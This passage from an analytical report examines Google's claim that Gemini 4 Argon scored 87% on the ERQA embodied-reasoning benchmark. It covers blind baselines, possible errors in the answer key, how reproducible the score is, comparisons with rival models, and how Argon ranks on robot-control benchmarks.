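A model may also be able to answer some questions from the wording alone. Researchers measure this with a blind baseline, in which the model receives the text but no images. *Gemini Robotics* gives no blind baseline with its ERQA results, and no one else seems to have published one. Blind baselines on similar benchmarks have varied widely.

*Answering Without Arriving* (2026) examines a benchmark of 800 questions about what a camera recorded along a route through several rooms. Random guessing would score 33.0%. A model scored 39.0% when it saw only the answer options, and 45.4% when it saw both the questions and the options but no images. On questions about the order of events, it scored 60.3% from the options alone.

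Even the number of images could reveal the answer. In 69 of 116 questions about how many rooms the camera had visited, the number of images equaled the correct number of rooms. Counting the images would score 59.5%, compared with 39.7% for always giving the most common answer. Some ERQA questions also have several images, though the examples in *Gemini Robotics* don't suggest this pattern.

*Lost on Campus* (2026) reported a more reassuring result. Without the images, Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-27B scored about the same on the paper's spatial questions as random guessing or always choosing the most common answer. It did much better with the images. Spatial questions can therefore be written so that they can't be answered from the text, and a blind baseline is an easy way to check.

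Questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* show why a correct answer given without the picture can mean very little. One question was whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the conductor. Without the picture, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered that the conductor was too far away, but this was only a guess between yes and no. Another question was what had probably caused a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing. The wording pointed towards a flood, and the model invented broken trees and exposed roots to support its answer.

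Multiple-choice questions make this kind of success easier. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) notes that models scored lower on the SpatiaLab benchmark when they had to write their own answers than when they chose from a list. It also cites tests in which models did better at spatial questions without the images than with them.

ERQA's questions are probably harder to answer from the text alone than the route benchmark's. The question about three dials is impossible to answer without seeing where the lines point, and several other examples refer to coloured arrows or dots on the image. Text clues also don't seem to help a model much, since leading models in February 2025 had both the text and the images and still got fewer than half the questions right when they answered directly. A stronger model might use those clues better, but most of the rise to 87% must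 come from something else, whether better use of the images or knowledge of the answers.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Even careful people make mistakes when they label questions by hand, particularly when a picture leaves an object's depth uncertain. There seems to be no published audit of ERQA's answers.

Audits of other image benchmarks have found enough errors to affect results. *RePOPE* (2025) rechecked the answers in POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. In one part of the benchmark, the number of objects that models wrongly claimed to see almost doubled after the correction, because the old key had marked many of those claims as right. A faulty key can therefore hide a model's mistakes as well as penalise correct answers.

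An audit can miss errors too. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of wrong labels in image-recognition benchmarks, the annotator first judged 30 labels whose correctness the researchers already knew. The annotator never rejected a correct label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the observed error rate by 0.71, the share of wrong labels the annotator caught. With this correction, an observed error rate of 10% would give an estimated true rate of about 14%.

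The same study found that wrong labels are more common among the images that models get wrong, which matters more as scores rise. If 12 of ERQA's 400 listed answers were wrong and a model answered all 12 questions correctly, they would make up about 6% of its apparent mistakes at a score of 48.3%. For Argon, which missed about 52 questions, they would make up 23%. A model may therefore be unable to gain some of the remaining 13 points without reproducing the key's errors, as a model that had memorised the key would.

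A question can also have a correct answer that the images don't show. The benchmark examined in *Answering Without Arriving* has questions about whether an object had disappeared by the end of the route. For some of these questions, the images listed as evidence show only the first and last times the object was visible, so they don't show that it later disappeared.

A human baseline would help show how many ERQA questions are unclear or wrong. Argon's 87% would leave plenty of room for improvement if careful people agreed with the answer key on 98% of the questions, but it would be close to the limit if they agreed on only 90%. *Gemini Robotics* doesn't include a human score with its ERQA results, and there doesn't seem to be one elsewhere, so we can't say whether 87% is above or below human level.

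### What it would take to reproduce the 87%

Google has released the benchmark and provided access to the model, the two things an outside tester needs most. It has disclosed much less about how it ran the test. Rao's post includes long prompts for its robot demonstrations but no ERQA prompt alongside the score.

| What a tester needs | What Google has made available |
|---|---|
| Questions, images and answer key | Public since March 2025 |
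| The model | Available through the API, but requests for Argon go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December |
| Prompt | Not given with the score |
| Amount of reasoning | Not given with the score |
| Tools | Only the phrase "pure reasoning" |
| Number of runs, and how Google combined them | Not given with the score |
| Image size and method of extracting the letter | Not given with the score |
| Argon's answer to each question | Not given with the score |

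Google DeepMind's main page for Gemini 4 doesn't provide the missing details. Its results table covers 17 benchmarks, including tests of reading charts and reconstructing floor plans, but not ERQA.

To check that Argon beat its rivals, readers would need the same details for every other model, as well as who ran each test. Google has provided some of this information for other releases. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) specifies for individual benchmarks whether Google calculated the scores or took them from an outside leaderboard. For Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google DeepMind generally used rival companies' self-reported scores, and ran the tests through those companies' APIs when there were none. A self-reported score may come from a different prompt or amount of reasoning, and the 2025 experiment shows how much such differences can affect the result.

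An outside tester could still make a reasonable attempt to reproduce the score by running Argon at its highest reasoning setting, with no tools and one try per question. If single runs typically vary by about one point, as in the example above, two runs with identical settings could easily differ by two points, so a score of 85% or 89% would be consistent with Google's figure. A score of 78% would suggest that Google had used different settings, but the tester couldn't tell which ones.

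## How Argon compares with earlier Gemini models and with rivals

When Google DeepMind first ran ERQA, in February 2025, its own Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental had the best score of the models that answered immediately, at 48.3%. Twenty months later, Argon scored 87%, which reduced the number of mistakes on the 400 questions from 207 to about 52. It is harder to tell how far Argon is ahead of its contemporaries, because Google published those models' ERQA scores only in an image.

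### ERQA scores since February 2025

No independent organisation seems to run ERQA on every new model. LLM Stats' public ERQA leaderboard lists scores for 18 models, all self-reported and unverified. GPT-5 is first with 65.7%, and Argon isn't included. Anyone who wants to compare models over time has to collect scores from developers and research papers, which used different settings.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) has the most useful set of ERQA scores from a rival, covering eight of the company's models. OpenAI ran its reasoning models, including GPT-5 and o3, at high reasoning effort. For some other tests it notes whether the models could use tools, but it doesn't for ERQA.

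Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series has some of the best published ERQA results among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The *Qwen3.5 27B* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, lists six ERQA scores, the highest of which is 64.8%. That score appears to belong to the 35-billion-weight version, because LLM Stats ranks that version below GPT-5 and above o3, which scored 64.0%. Larger and newer open-weight models exist, so 64.8% may no longer be the open-weight record.

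*ABot-ER* (2026), an October paper on a small model for embodied reasoning, compares that model with nine other small open models, most of them trained for robotics or spatial tasks. Their ERQA scores range from 35.2% to 47.3%.

| Date | Model | ERQA score | Who reported it | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (history) | Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental | 48.3% | Google DeepMind | Immediate answer |
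| February 2025 (history) | GPT-4o | 47.0% | Google DeepMind | Immediate answer |
| February 2025 (history) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.5% | Google DeepMind | Immediate answer |
| February 2025 (history) | Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental | 54.8% | Google DeepMind | Reasoning first |
| August 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 44.3% | OpenAI | Not a reasoning model |
| August 2025 | o3 | 64.0% | OpenAI | High reasoning effort |
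| August 2025 | GPT-5 mini | 62.9% | OpenAI | High reasoning effort |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | OpenAI | High reasoning effort |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 66.0% | BAAI FlagEval | Outside test |
| Early 2026 | Qwen3.5, 35-billion version | 64.8% | Alibaba, on Hugging Face | Developer's own figure |
| 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.2% | The RynnUnify paper | Letter only |
| October 2026 | ABot-ER | 47.3% | *ABot-ER* | Developers' own figure |
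| 13 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | Rao, for Google | "Pure reasoning" |

Small differences between scores from different testers mean little. OpenAI reports 50.1% for GPT-5 nano, its smallest GPT-5 model, but BAAI FlagEval measured 45.8%, about 17 fewer correct answers. The gap is wider for RynnBrain-8B, which scored 46.8% in the RynnUnify paper and 40.4% in *ABot-ER*. So there is no good reason to rank Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5, o3 and the best Qwen3.5 model, which are all within two points, or eight questions, of each other.

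Some of the scores may also be averages. GPT-5 mini's 62.9% and GPT-5 nano's 50.1% don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 400, which suggests OpenAI ran the test several times or left out a few questions.

The table lacks several useful models. Google's announcements of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and ER 2 give no ERQA percentage in their text, and its headline figure for ER 1.5 is an average over many benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's best general model in early 2026, is also missing. Meta compared it with its own model, Muse Spark, on ERQA, but *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* describes the settings without giving the scores.

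### How large the gain is

Argon almost certainly reasoned before answering, so it is fairer to compare its score with the 54.8% that Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental scored when it also reasoned first. By that comparison, Google's best result has risen by about 32 points, or 129 questions.

OpenAI's scores suggest that much of the early improvement came from training models to reason at length. GPT-4.1, which doesn't do this, scored 44.3%, slightly below GPT-4o's score in Google DeepMind's test. The reasoning model o3 got 79 more questions right than GPT-4.1. GPT-5 got only about seven more right than o3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

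Claude Sonnet 5's score is consistent with this. When it could output only a letter, it got 46.2%, compared with 35.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a similar restriction in February 2025. That is a clear improvement, but the 2026 model is still slightly below Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental's score without reasoning. Models from different companies have different strengths, so this is only weak evidence that immediate answers have improved slowly.

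But reasoning before answering can't be the whole explanation for Argon's score. GPT-5 reasoned at high effort and still missed about 137 questions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the closest model in the table to a direct predecessor of Argon, missed 136. Argon missed about 52, a drop of roughly three-fifths in about a year.

This 21-point gain is around seven times the standard error of the difference. Even if BAAI FlagEval's settings lowered Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score by six points, about the size of the discrepancy for RynnBrain-8B, Argon would still be 15 points ahead. Google therefore has good evidence that Argon does much better on ERQA than the leading models of late 2025.

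The scores don't show what caused the improvement. Argon may be better at seeing small details, working out how objects move, or avoiding mistakes in long chains of reasoning. Its training data may also have included more questions of this kind, or leaked ERQA questions. Rao's text gives only the total score, but results for each of ERQA's eight categories would help narrow down the cause. For example, a large gain on pointing and state estimation would suggest better perception, while a gain mostly on action and trajectory questions would suggest better reasoning about movement.

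The small models in *ABot-ER* have made much less progress. The model ABot-ER has the best ERQA score of the ten, about five questions ahead of Cosmos3 Nano, which scored 46.1%. But in October 2026 it was still slightly below Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental's immediate answers from February 2025, and 40 points below Argon. The nearest general-purpose model, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, scored 17 points higher than ABot-ER. It is several times larger than most of the models in the paper, so its advantage may come from size rather than general training.

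Model size doesn't decide the score either. If LLM Stats' order is right, the Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion weights beat the version with 122 billion, which scored 62.0%. The difference is 11 questions and could be luck, but a model more than three times as large would normally be expected to score higher. GPT-5 was likewise only about 11 questions ahead of GPT-5 mini.

### Argon and Google's robotics models

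Google's Gemini Robotics-ER models are the obvious comparison for a general model that does well on ERQA, but the figures Google has published for them mostly measure something else.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* gives average scores across 15 benchmarks, including ERQA, of 62.8 for ER 1.5, 60.6 for GPT-5 and 59.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the other benchmarks, such as Where2Place, require coordinates instead of a multiple-choice letter. These averages shouldn't be compared with ERQA scores, since GPT-5 scores 65.7% on ERQA alone, five points above its average.

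ER 1.5's lead in the average doesn't show that it beat GPT-5 on ERQA. If all 15 benchmarks counted equally, ER 1.5 could have scored 15 points lower than GPT-5 on ERQA and made up for it by scoring about 3.4 points higher on each of the other 14. The average does suggest that special training gave ER 1.5 a modest advantage over the general models of its time across a broad set of tests.

That advantage didn't last. When Graesser and Xu introduced ER 1.6 in April 2026, they compared it with ER 1.5 and with Gemini 3.0 Flash, a newer general model from Google's cheaper class. ER 1.5 read gauges and other instruments correctly 23% of the time, and Gemini 3.0 Flash 67%. Some of the gap may be due to zooming in with agentic vision, which ER 1.5 didn't support. But Gemini 3.0 Flash also did better on the simpler task of pointing to the tools in a cluttered picture. ER 1.5 miscounted the hammers,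 missed the scissors and pointed to a wheelbarrow that wasn't there, while Gemini 3.0 Flash had trouble only with the pliers.

ER 1.6 then put the robotics line ahead again. It read instruments correctly 86% of the time without agentic vision, 19 points more than Gemini 3.0 Flash. It was also better at recognising risks of injury, by 6% in written scenarios and 10% in videos. The general model still did better on one safety test, which involved drawing boxes around objects that a robot could safely handle. Graesser and Xu don't mention ERQA, but their results suggest that specialised training still helps when the general model is about the same age.

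ER 2 followed on 30 July 2026. Google's announcement listed ERQA among the tests on which ER 2 had the highest accuracy of the models compared, though the score appears only in a chart. ER 2 also led in judging how far a task had progressed, with 57.4% accuracy at placing each video frame in one of five stages. It was 91.3% accurate at finding the exact moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, which Google described as close to the accuracy of much larger models. Larger general models were apparently about as good as ER 2 at that task, or slightly better, even before Argon.

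Google presented Argon as the leader on ERQA eleven weeks after ER 2's release. Argon has probably overtaken ER 2, but Rao claims only that it beats "every other frontier model", and ER 2 might not count as one. The post's short description for search engines has no such restriction. It describes Argon as "leading the ERQA benchmark", which would be wrong if ER 2 had a higher score.

Special training could still be useful even if Argon clearly beat ER 2. Google built ER 2 on Gemini 3.5 Flash and trained it on additional embodied reasoning data, according to the model's official fact sheet, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). Argon belongs to a newer generation and isn't a Flash model, so it could beat ER 2 because it is more capable overall, just as Gemini 3.0 Flash beat ER 1.5 at reading gauges. Measuring the effect of special training requires comparing a robotics model with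 the general model it was built on, such as ER 2 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. For Argon, that would require a Gemini Robotics-ER model built on Argon.

Speed is also a practical reason for Google to keep a separate line. Google designed ER 2 to respond quickly enough for a moving robot, and says it finds moments in video four times as fast as larger models that are equally accurate. A developer might reasonably choose ER 2 over a model that gets more ERQA questions right but takes much longer to answer.

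### What Google's comparison chart leaves unclear

Rao's claim that Argon outperforms every other frontier model rests on a chart published as an image directly below it. The text of the post doesn't include any rival's name or score. No reliable written version of the chart seems to exist elsewhere, so any runner-up or score given here would be a guess.

*Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, searched the text of four Google documents about Argon, including Rao's post, for nine names of rivals and found none. Google did name three rivals in an image, the main results table from Argon's launch: OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Google may have used the same three for ERQA, but the ERQA chart is a separate image, and the audit doesn't list the models in that chart.

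The launch table still helps show how Google compares models. By the audit's count, Argon was alone in first place on 13 of the 19 rows, tied on one and behind on five. Google published the rows where Argon trailed, which makes it a little less likely that the company shows only flattering comparisons. But a robotics post that highlights a single benchmark gives no such reassurance, because Google could have chosen the benchmark after seeing the results.

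The audit also shows why the choice of rivals matters. Google's launch table didn't include Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored 67.04 on the Vals Index, an outside measure of AI models, second only to Argon's 68.90. The ERQA chart could also be missing Argon's closest competitor on that benchmark.

Reading numbers from an image can introduce mistakes. The news site Mashable counted 18 results in the launch table and 14 first places for Argon, while the audit counted 19 and 13. They agreed on the five results where Argon was behind. A misread bar would be a serious problem for ERQA, where a few points could decide whether the lead is meaningful.

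The significance of Argon's lead depends on the runner-up's score, which is missing. A score of about 82% or less would put the next model at least 20 questions behind, a gap that chance would be unlikely to explain. A score of 86% would put it only four questions behind, which is effectively a tie. For scores in between, the totals alone wouldn't show whether the lead was due to chance.

The comparison also depends on how Google tested the other models. Developers can disclose this, as Meta did when it compared Muse Spark with Grok 4.2, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta ran every model at its highest reasoning effort, with one attempt per question. The prompt asked for a step-by-step solution followed by a single letter in a box, and Meta counted an answer as correct only if that letter matched the key.

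For each rival, Meta used the higher of the developer's reported score and Meta's own measurement. This rule favours the rivals, so it would make a lead for Meta's model more convincing. The rule would be especially useful on ERQA, where two testers can get results several points apart for the same model. Rao doesn't say whether Google followed a similar rule. If Google ran the rivals at a lower reasoning effort or with an unsuitable prompt, a lead of five points could disappear, though a lead of 15 or 20 probably wouldn't.

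### Whether Argon still leads in December 2026

Argon's newer competitors include Google's own Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's current model, Claude Fable 5.2. Argon's first place on ERQA has not been confirmed against any of these, so it is safer to call the 87% the leading score that Google reported in October than the current record.

Argon may have lost the lead. ER 2 seems to have held it for 11 weeks at most, and nearly eight weeks have passed since Google said Argon was ahead. Google is also about to replace Argon with Carbon for all API users. A company would not normally replace a model with one that is worse at understanding images, although it might accept a small loss on one benchmark for lower costs or better results elsewhere.

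A newer model would need only 349 correct answers to pass Argon, but a lead that small would be meaningless. It would have to get perhaps 90% or 91% right to be clearly better, and mistakes in the answer key may make scores in that range hard to interpret. Several models may well now be so close together near the top of ERQA that the benchmark can no longer separate them.

An outside tester could settle most of this at little cost by running the current models on the 400 public questions, using the same prompt and each model's highest reasoning effort. The tester would have to run Argon before Carbon replaces it on 15 December. Publishing every model's answer to every question would also show whether the leading models make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes would point to faulty questions.

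## How Argon performs when it controls a robot

Google published several robot demonstrations alongside Argon's ERQA score. Within a week, two outside groups had compared how well Argon and rival models control a robot directly, without a VLA. Argon came third of five on a real robot arm and last of four in simulation. Neither ranking is very reliable, but OpenAI's models beat Argon in both.

### Google's demonstrations

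In one of Rao's demonstrations, Argon controls Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm. Spot has to pick up two soda cans and drop them into a pedal bin, so it must stand on three legs, press the pedal with the fourth and hold the can over the opening. Argon first built a copy of the bin in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and practised balancing there. It then stepped on the real pedal, checked that the gripper was over the middle of the bin and let go of the can.

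Google's engineers did part of the planning in the prompt. They told Argon roughly where the cans were and gave it a ready-made skill for moving Spot and handling objects. They also told it to check in the front cameras that the foot was over the centre of the pedal, and to have two other AI agents confirm the positions of the foot and the hand. Argon still had to build a simulation close enough to reality for the practice to be useful, and to judge from camera images whether Spot was in the right place. Judging positions is close to what some ERQA questions test, but building the simulation is a coding task, which ERQA doesn't include.

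In the demonstration with the fallen mug, Argon uses a simple arm to stand the mug upright and put a crumpled napkin inside. Rao calls this zero-shot control, which normally means that the model had no training or worked examples for the task. But the harness makes the task much easier by marking up the picture from the wrist camera. It adds a two-centimetre grid labelled with coordinates, a crosshair where the gripper's fingers will meet, brackets showing how far apart the fingers are, and a green line showing which way the object is lying. Argon can therefore read off positions and angles that it would otherwise have to estimate.

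The motion primitives also help. One lowers an object until it touches something, so Argon doesn't need the exact height of the table. If a grasp fails, the harness reports the failure and Argon can look again. Argon also decides at the start how closely to supervise the arm. It can use two to four commands for the whole task, four to seven if it pauses above the object to check the gripper's position, or up to 20 if it makes small corrections along the way.

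Argon still had to recognise that the mug was on its side, work out that it must be upright before the napkin could go in, and choose how to tilt the gripper. ERQA tests similar skills. The harness handled contact and most of the measuring, which ERQA doesn't test. A high ERQA score is probably most useful for a robot like this one, whose engineers have already solved the problems the benchmark doesn't cover.

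Another demonstration uses generated video instead of a physical robot. Argon steers a pair of robot hands to arrange five Scrabble tiles into the word "ARGON", and Gemini Omni, a Google model, generates video of what would happen next. Over 33 steps, Argon writes a prompt with a time for each movement, looks at frames from the resulting video and revises the prompt. This tests planning and error correction, but the tiles' movement is only as realistic as the video model makes it.

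Google also showed a humanoid robot from Apptronik that learns cornhole from video. In cornhole, players throw beanbags at a hole in a sloping board. Throwing is harder than moving a mug in one respect, because the robot can't correct a throw after letting go, so it has to adjust the next one.

Rao gives no success rate for Spot or for the arm. A video of a successful attempt shows that a system can do a task, but not how often it succeeds. If Spot succeeded at the bin task on one attempt in five, the engineers would need five takes on average to film a success.

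### Five models on a real robot arm

Artificial Analysis published AA-Robotics v0.1 on 14 October 2026, the day after Google announced the ERQA score. The test has eight tasks on a real robot arm. Artificial Analysis' article about a later test, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), calls AA-Robotics v0.1 a research preview and the firm's first step in this area.

| Model | Developer | AA-Robotics v0.1 score |
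|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 69.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 64.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 55.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 48.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 46.3 |

These are progress scores. A model earns partial credit for getting part of the way through a task, so Argon's 55.3 doesn't mean that it completed 55% of its attempts.

If the eight tasks count equally, each is worth 12.5 points. Argon scored 14.1 points below Astra, slightly more than one task, and 6.5 points above Claude Opus 5.5, about half a task. With so few tasks and attempts, a couple of lucky grasps could change the order in the middle of the ranking. Astra's lead over Argon is harder to attribute to luck, though a single task on which Astra scored full marks and Argon scored zero would account for most of it.

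Argon was also slow. It averaged about 52 minutes per task, while a human operator took about 20 seconds, roughly 150 times as fast. A robot this slow has time to pick up a fallen mug but not to stop a rolling ball, and few people would wait 52 minutes for it to clear a plate.

Each model worked in its own developer's coding harness, the software the company provides for writing and running programs. This is a sensible way to compare what customers can use, but the scores measure the model and harness together. Argon's 55.3 might have been higher or lower in OpenAI's software.

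### Last of four in simulation

RoboColiseum, a public platform for testing robot models in simulation, opened on 14 August 2026. Its 78 tasks cover instruction following, spatial understanding, adaptation to disturbances, and general manipulation. On 20 October it released a report on four language models. The fullest account of the results is *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 机器之心.

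All four models used the same harness, Agent2Act. The model looks at the scene and sets a target for the next movement. Agent2Act checks the command, converts it into motion and reports the result. The models received identical scenes and the tasks' original instructions, with no hints. The report also lists specialised policies, which are models trained to control robots. These kept their own training and control software, so only the language models were compared on roughly equal terms.

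| System | Type | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Paimon | Specialised policy | 77.54 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied | Specialised policy | 76.92 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Language model | 76.28 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Language model | 75.99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Language model | 70.91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Language model | 66.86 |

The spatial results are the most awkward for Google's claim, because spatial reasoning is the largest category in ERQA. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best spatial score of the four language models. According to 机器之心, Opus, Astra and Sol all beat the best specialised policy on both spatial understanding and instruction following. Argon isn't on that list, so it must have failed to beat that policy on at least one of the two. 新智元's more promotional *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* omits this distinction and credits language models in general with beating the policies in both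 categories.

On RoboColiseum, a model has to carry out the spatial tasks, so it could know exactly where a block belongs and still lose points by dropping it. A low spatial score therefore doesn't prove that the model misunderstood the scene.

General manipulation includes opening doors, pouring, stocking shelves and using two arms together. The four language models scored between 38.79 and 46.70, with Opus the highest, while the specialised policies in the report scored between 63.20 and 66.13. The weakest of those policies beat the best language model by more than 16 points, twice the spread among the language models. In October, switching between language models would therefore have made less difference to this kind of work than choosing a specialised policy.

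Argon's one clear success was a parcel-sorting task, where it scored 0.56, ahead of the other three language models. RoboColiseum also tested how well models adapt to five kinds of disturbance: changes to the lighting and background, the camera's position, the image quality, the wording of the instructions and the robot's starting pose. Argon beat Sol overall, but it trailed on every kind except image quality.

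The researchers lowered the image quality by dropping frames at random, blocking part of the lens and adding noise. Sol's score fell about 77 points from its instruction-following score of 95.50, which was enough to put Argon ahead overall. Argon lost about 26 points, Astra 32 and Opus 20. Even a 20-point loss would be serious on a robot with a dirty camera.

### What the harness contributes

The report also describes experiments in which the researchers removed parts of the harness to see how much each had helped. The experiments used only Astra, so the numbers don't apply directly to Argon, but both models depended on the same harness. The run times in the first row of the table come from 新智元, and the other figures come from 机器之心.

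| What the researchers removed | Success before | Success after | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on how far a movement missed its target | 90% | 80% | Planning decisions per task rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the average time from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes |
| Depth measurements | 90% | 80% | Movement steps per task rose from 118.8 to 158.2 |
| The record of earlier actions | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | Planning decisions rose from 27.5 to 66.5, and the average time from 65 to 132 minutes |

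The first two experiments used ten tasks, so a fall from 90% to 80% may reflect a single task and could easily be chance. The increase in the number of decisions is more convincing. Astra needed more than twice as many without feedback on its misses, presumably because it had to work out from a new picture what the harness had previously measured. Without depth, Astra issued more movements but, according to 新智元, finished sooner on average.

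In the third experiment, Astra had to put blocks into a box. It failed twice without its record of earlier actions. Both times it picked up the block, then repeated much the same movement at the box without making progress. ERQA's separate questions don't test this kind of memory.

The researchers also tried giving Astra better instructions, outside the ranked test. Told only to lift a cooking pot, it approached with its grippers at awkward angles and failed. When they explained how to grasp the pot, it lined up both grippers with the handles and held the pot steadily. Astra could follow a good plan for the grasp but hadn't come up with one. ERQA always lists the correct action among the choices, so a model can answer correctly without coming up with the action itself.

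Astra failed at more precise tasks even after it had picked up the right object. It put a round block into a hole, but couldn't get a charging plug into a phone because the plug was turned the wrong way. With two robot hands that had 20 finger joints each, it could touch a bowl but not grip it stably. It still failed when the researchers gave it more information about the fingers' positions and shapes.

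The researchers then connected Astra to a real two-armed robot, the ARX Lift2, with three cameras. It could choose, pick up, place and stack objects, though slowly. It kept missing a towel and a piece of clothing until the researchers added depth measurements, and then it folded both. 机器之心 notes that the researchers changed some of the instructions at the same time, so the depth measurements may not fully explain the improvement. Astra never completed a longer sequence of folds.

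These few trials give some support to the simulator. RoboColiseum makes a much stronger claim, that simulated and real results have an 89.5% correlation and differ by less than 10% for the same model. 新智元 repeats these figures but doesn't describe the robots, tasks or models behind them. They may come from specialised policies, in which case they might not hold for a language model working through Agent2Act.

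Even if both figures are right, the ranking could be wrong. Only 9.4 points separated Opus, the best language model, from Argon, the worst, so an error of nearly 10% in either direction could reverse their order on real robots. A high correlation doesn't rule this out, because a simulator can reliably separate good robot models from poor ones and still often rank similar ones in the wrong order.

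### Newer tests and newer models

On 25 November Artificial Analysis published AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. The robot has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model gets five practice attempts at a task and can keep any notes and code it writes. It then makes ten scored attempts, each in a new room with different lighting, layout and details.

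GPT-6.2 Astra led with 71.0, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. Artificial Analysis reports 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, which at ten per model implies nine models. Any Gemini 4 model among them scored no higher than 53.7, at least 17 points behind Astra.

Partial credit added about ten points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 71, since the model fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Fable 5.2 succeeded 43 times and Sol 41 times, too small a difference to rank one above the other.

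Three of the ten tasks are labeled "Embodied Reasoning": playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and making a chess move that gives checkmate. The model has to work out each answer and then carry it out with the robot. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect on the piano and the abacus, and most models played the full melody in most of their attempts.

The models did much worse at household chores. Only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in those 90 attempts, and no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine. Knowing that a dish belongs in the rack takes little reasoning, so the difficulty must lie mainly in gripping the dish, moving it and letting go in the right place. Any of these models could probably answer a multiple-choice question about the same dishwasher easily.

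Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) suggests that the October rankings are already dated. On Playground's Robot Intelligence Index, which combines results from several benchmarks, the best robot policy improved more than ninefold between August and November, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous 12 months. Playground attributes the recent acceleration to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Language models now hold the top two places on the index, ahead of every model designed specifically for robots.

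That is a change from RoboColiseum's October report, in which two specialised policies had the highest overall scores. Some of the difference may come from the choice of tasks, but the language models have also improved. Across the five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the leading policy still has a success rate of 80% or more on only 43% of tasks, up from 25% three months earlier.

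### Comparing the robot rankings with ERQA

Google claims Argon ranks first on ERQA, but it ranked third on AA-Robotics v0.1 and fourth on RoboColiseum. If Google's claim covers all the models in these tests, Argon's lower positions limit how closely the other two rankings can agree with ERQA's, even though the order of its rivals on ERQA is uncertain.

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On AA-Robotics v0.1, Argon's d is 2. Even if the other four models were in the same order on both tests, Σd² would be 6 and the correlation 0.7, and it would fall to −0.7 if their order were reversed.

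Argon's ranks on ERQA and RoboColiseum differ by three places (d = 3). Even in the best case, where the other three models are in the same order on both tests, Σd² is 12 and the rank correlation is −0.2, so the ERQA order is slightly closer to the reverse of the RoboColiseum order than to a match.

Four or five models are far too few to establish a correlation, so this result is less damaging to ERQA than it sounds. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways. Two unrelated rankings would match perfectly or be exact opposites in two cases out of 120, or 1.7% of the time. If we also count rankings that are one swap of neighbours away from a perfect match or reversal, the figure rises to 8.3%, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With five models, then, only a perfect match or reversal would be significant. With four models, even a perfect match wouldn't be, because there are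 only 24 possible orders and the chance of a perfect match or reversal is two in 24, or 8.3%.

Argon's last place on RoboColiseum could also be chance, since any one of four models would finish last a quarter of the time if the ranking were random. The results can't show that ERQA scores are unrelated to robot control. A comparison of 20 or 30 models, including weak ones, might well find a strong relationship, because a model that can't tell a mug from a bowl will do badly both on ERQA and at controlling a robot.

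The two robot tests also rank models differently from each other. Among the four models with results on both, Claude Opus 5.5 came last on AA-Robotics v0.1 and first on RoboColiseum, while the other three kept the same order. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.2, which is also the highest possible correlation between ERQA and RoboColiseum. Since the two robot tests put different models first, it would be unreasonable to expect a set of questions about images to predict both rankings.

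Argon's results against OpenAI's models are more consistent. Astra beat Argon by 14.1 points on the real arm and 9.1 in simulation, and Sol beat it by 9.3 and 4.1. The tests used different tasks and harnesses, so a quirk in one of them is unlikely to explain all four results. Together, the results are fairly good evidence that Argon was not the best language model for controlling robots in October, despite its lead on ERQA.

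### Harnesses, attempts and reasoning settings

A change of harness could account for much larger gaps than these. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested GPT-6 Astra for the data company Toloka on a two-armed robot. When Astra controlled the movements itself from what it saw, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it instead had to select ready-made movements from text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts, even on the simpler test.

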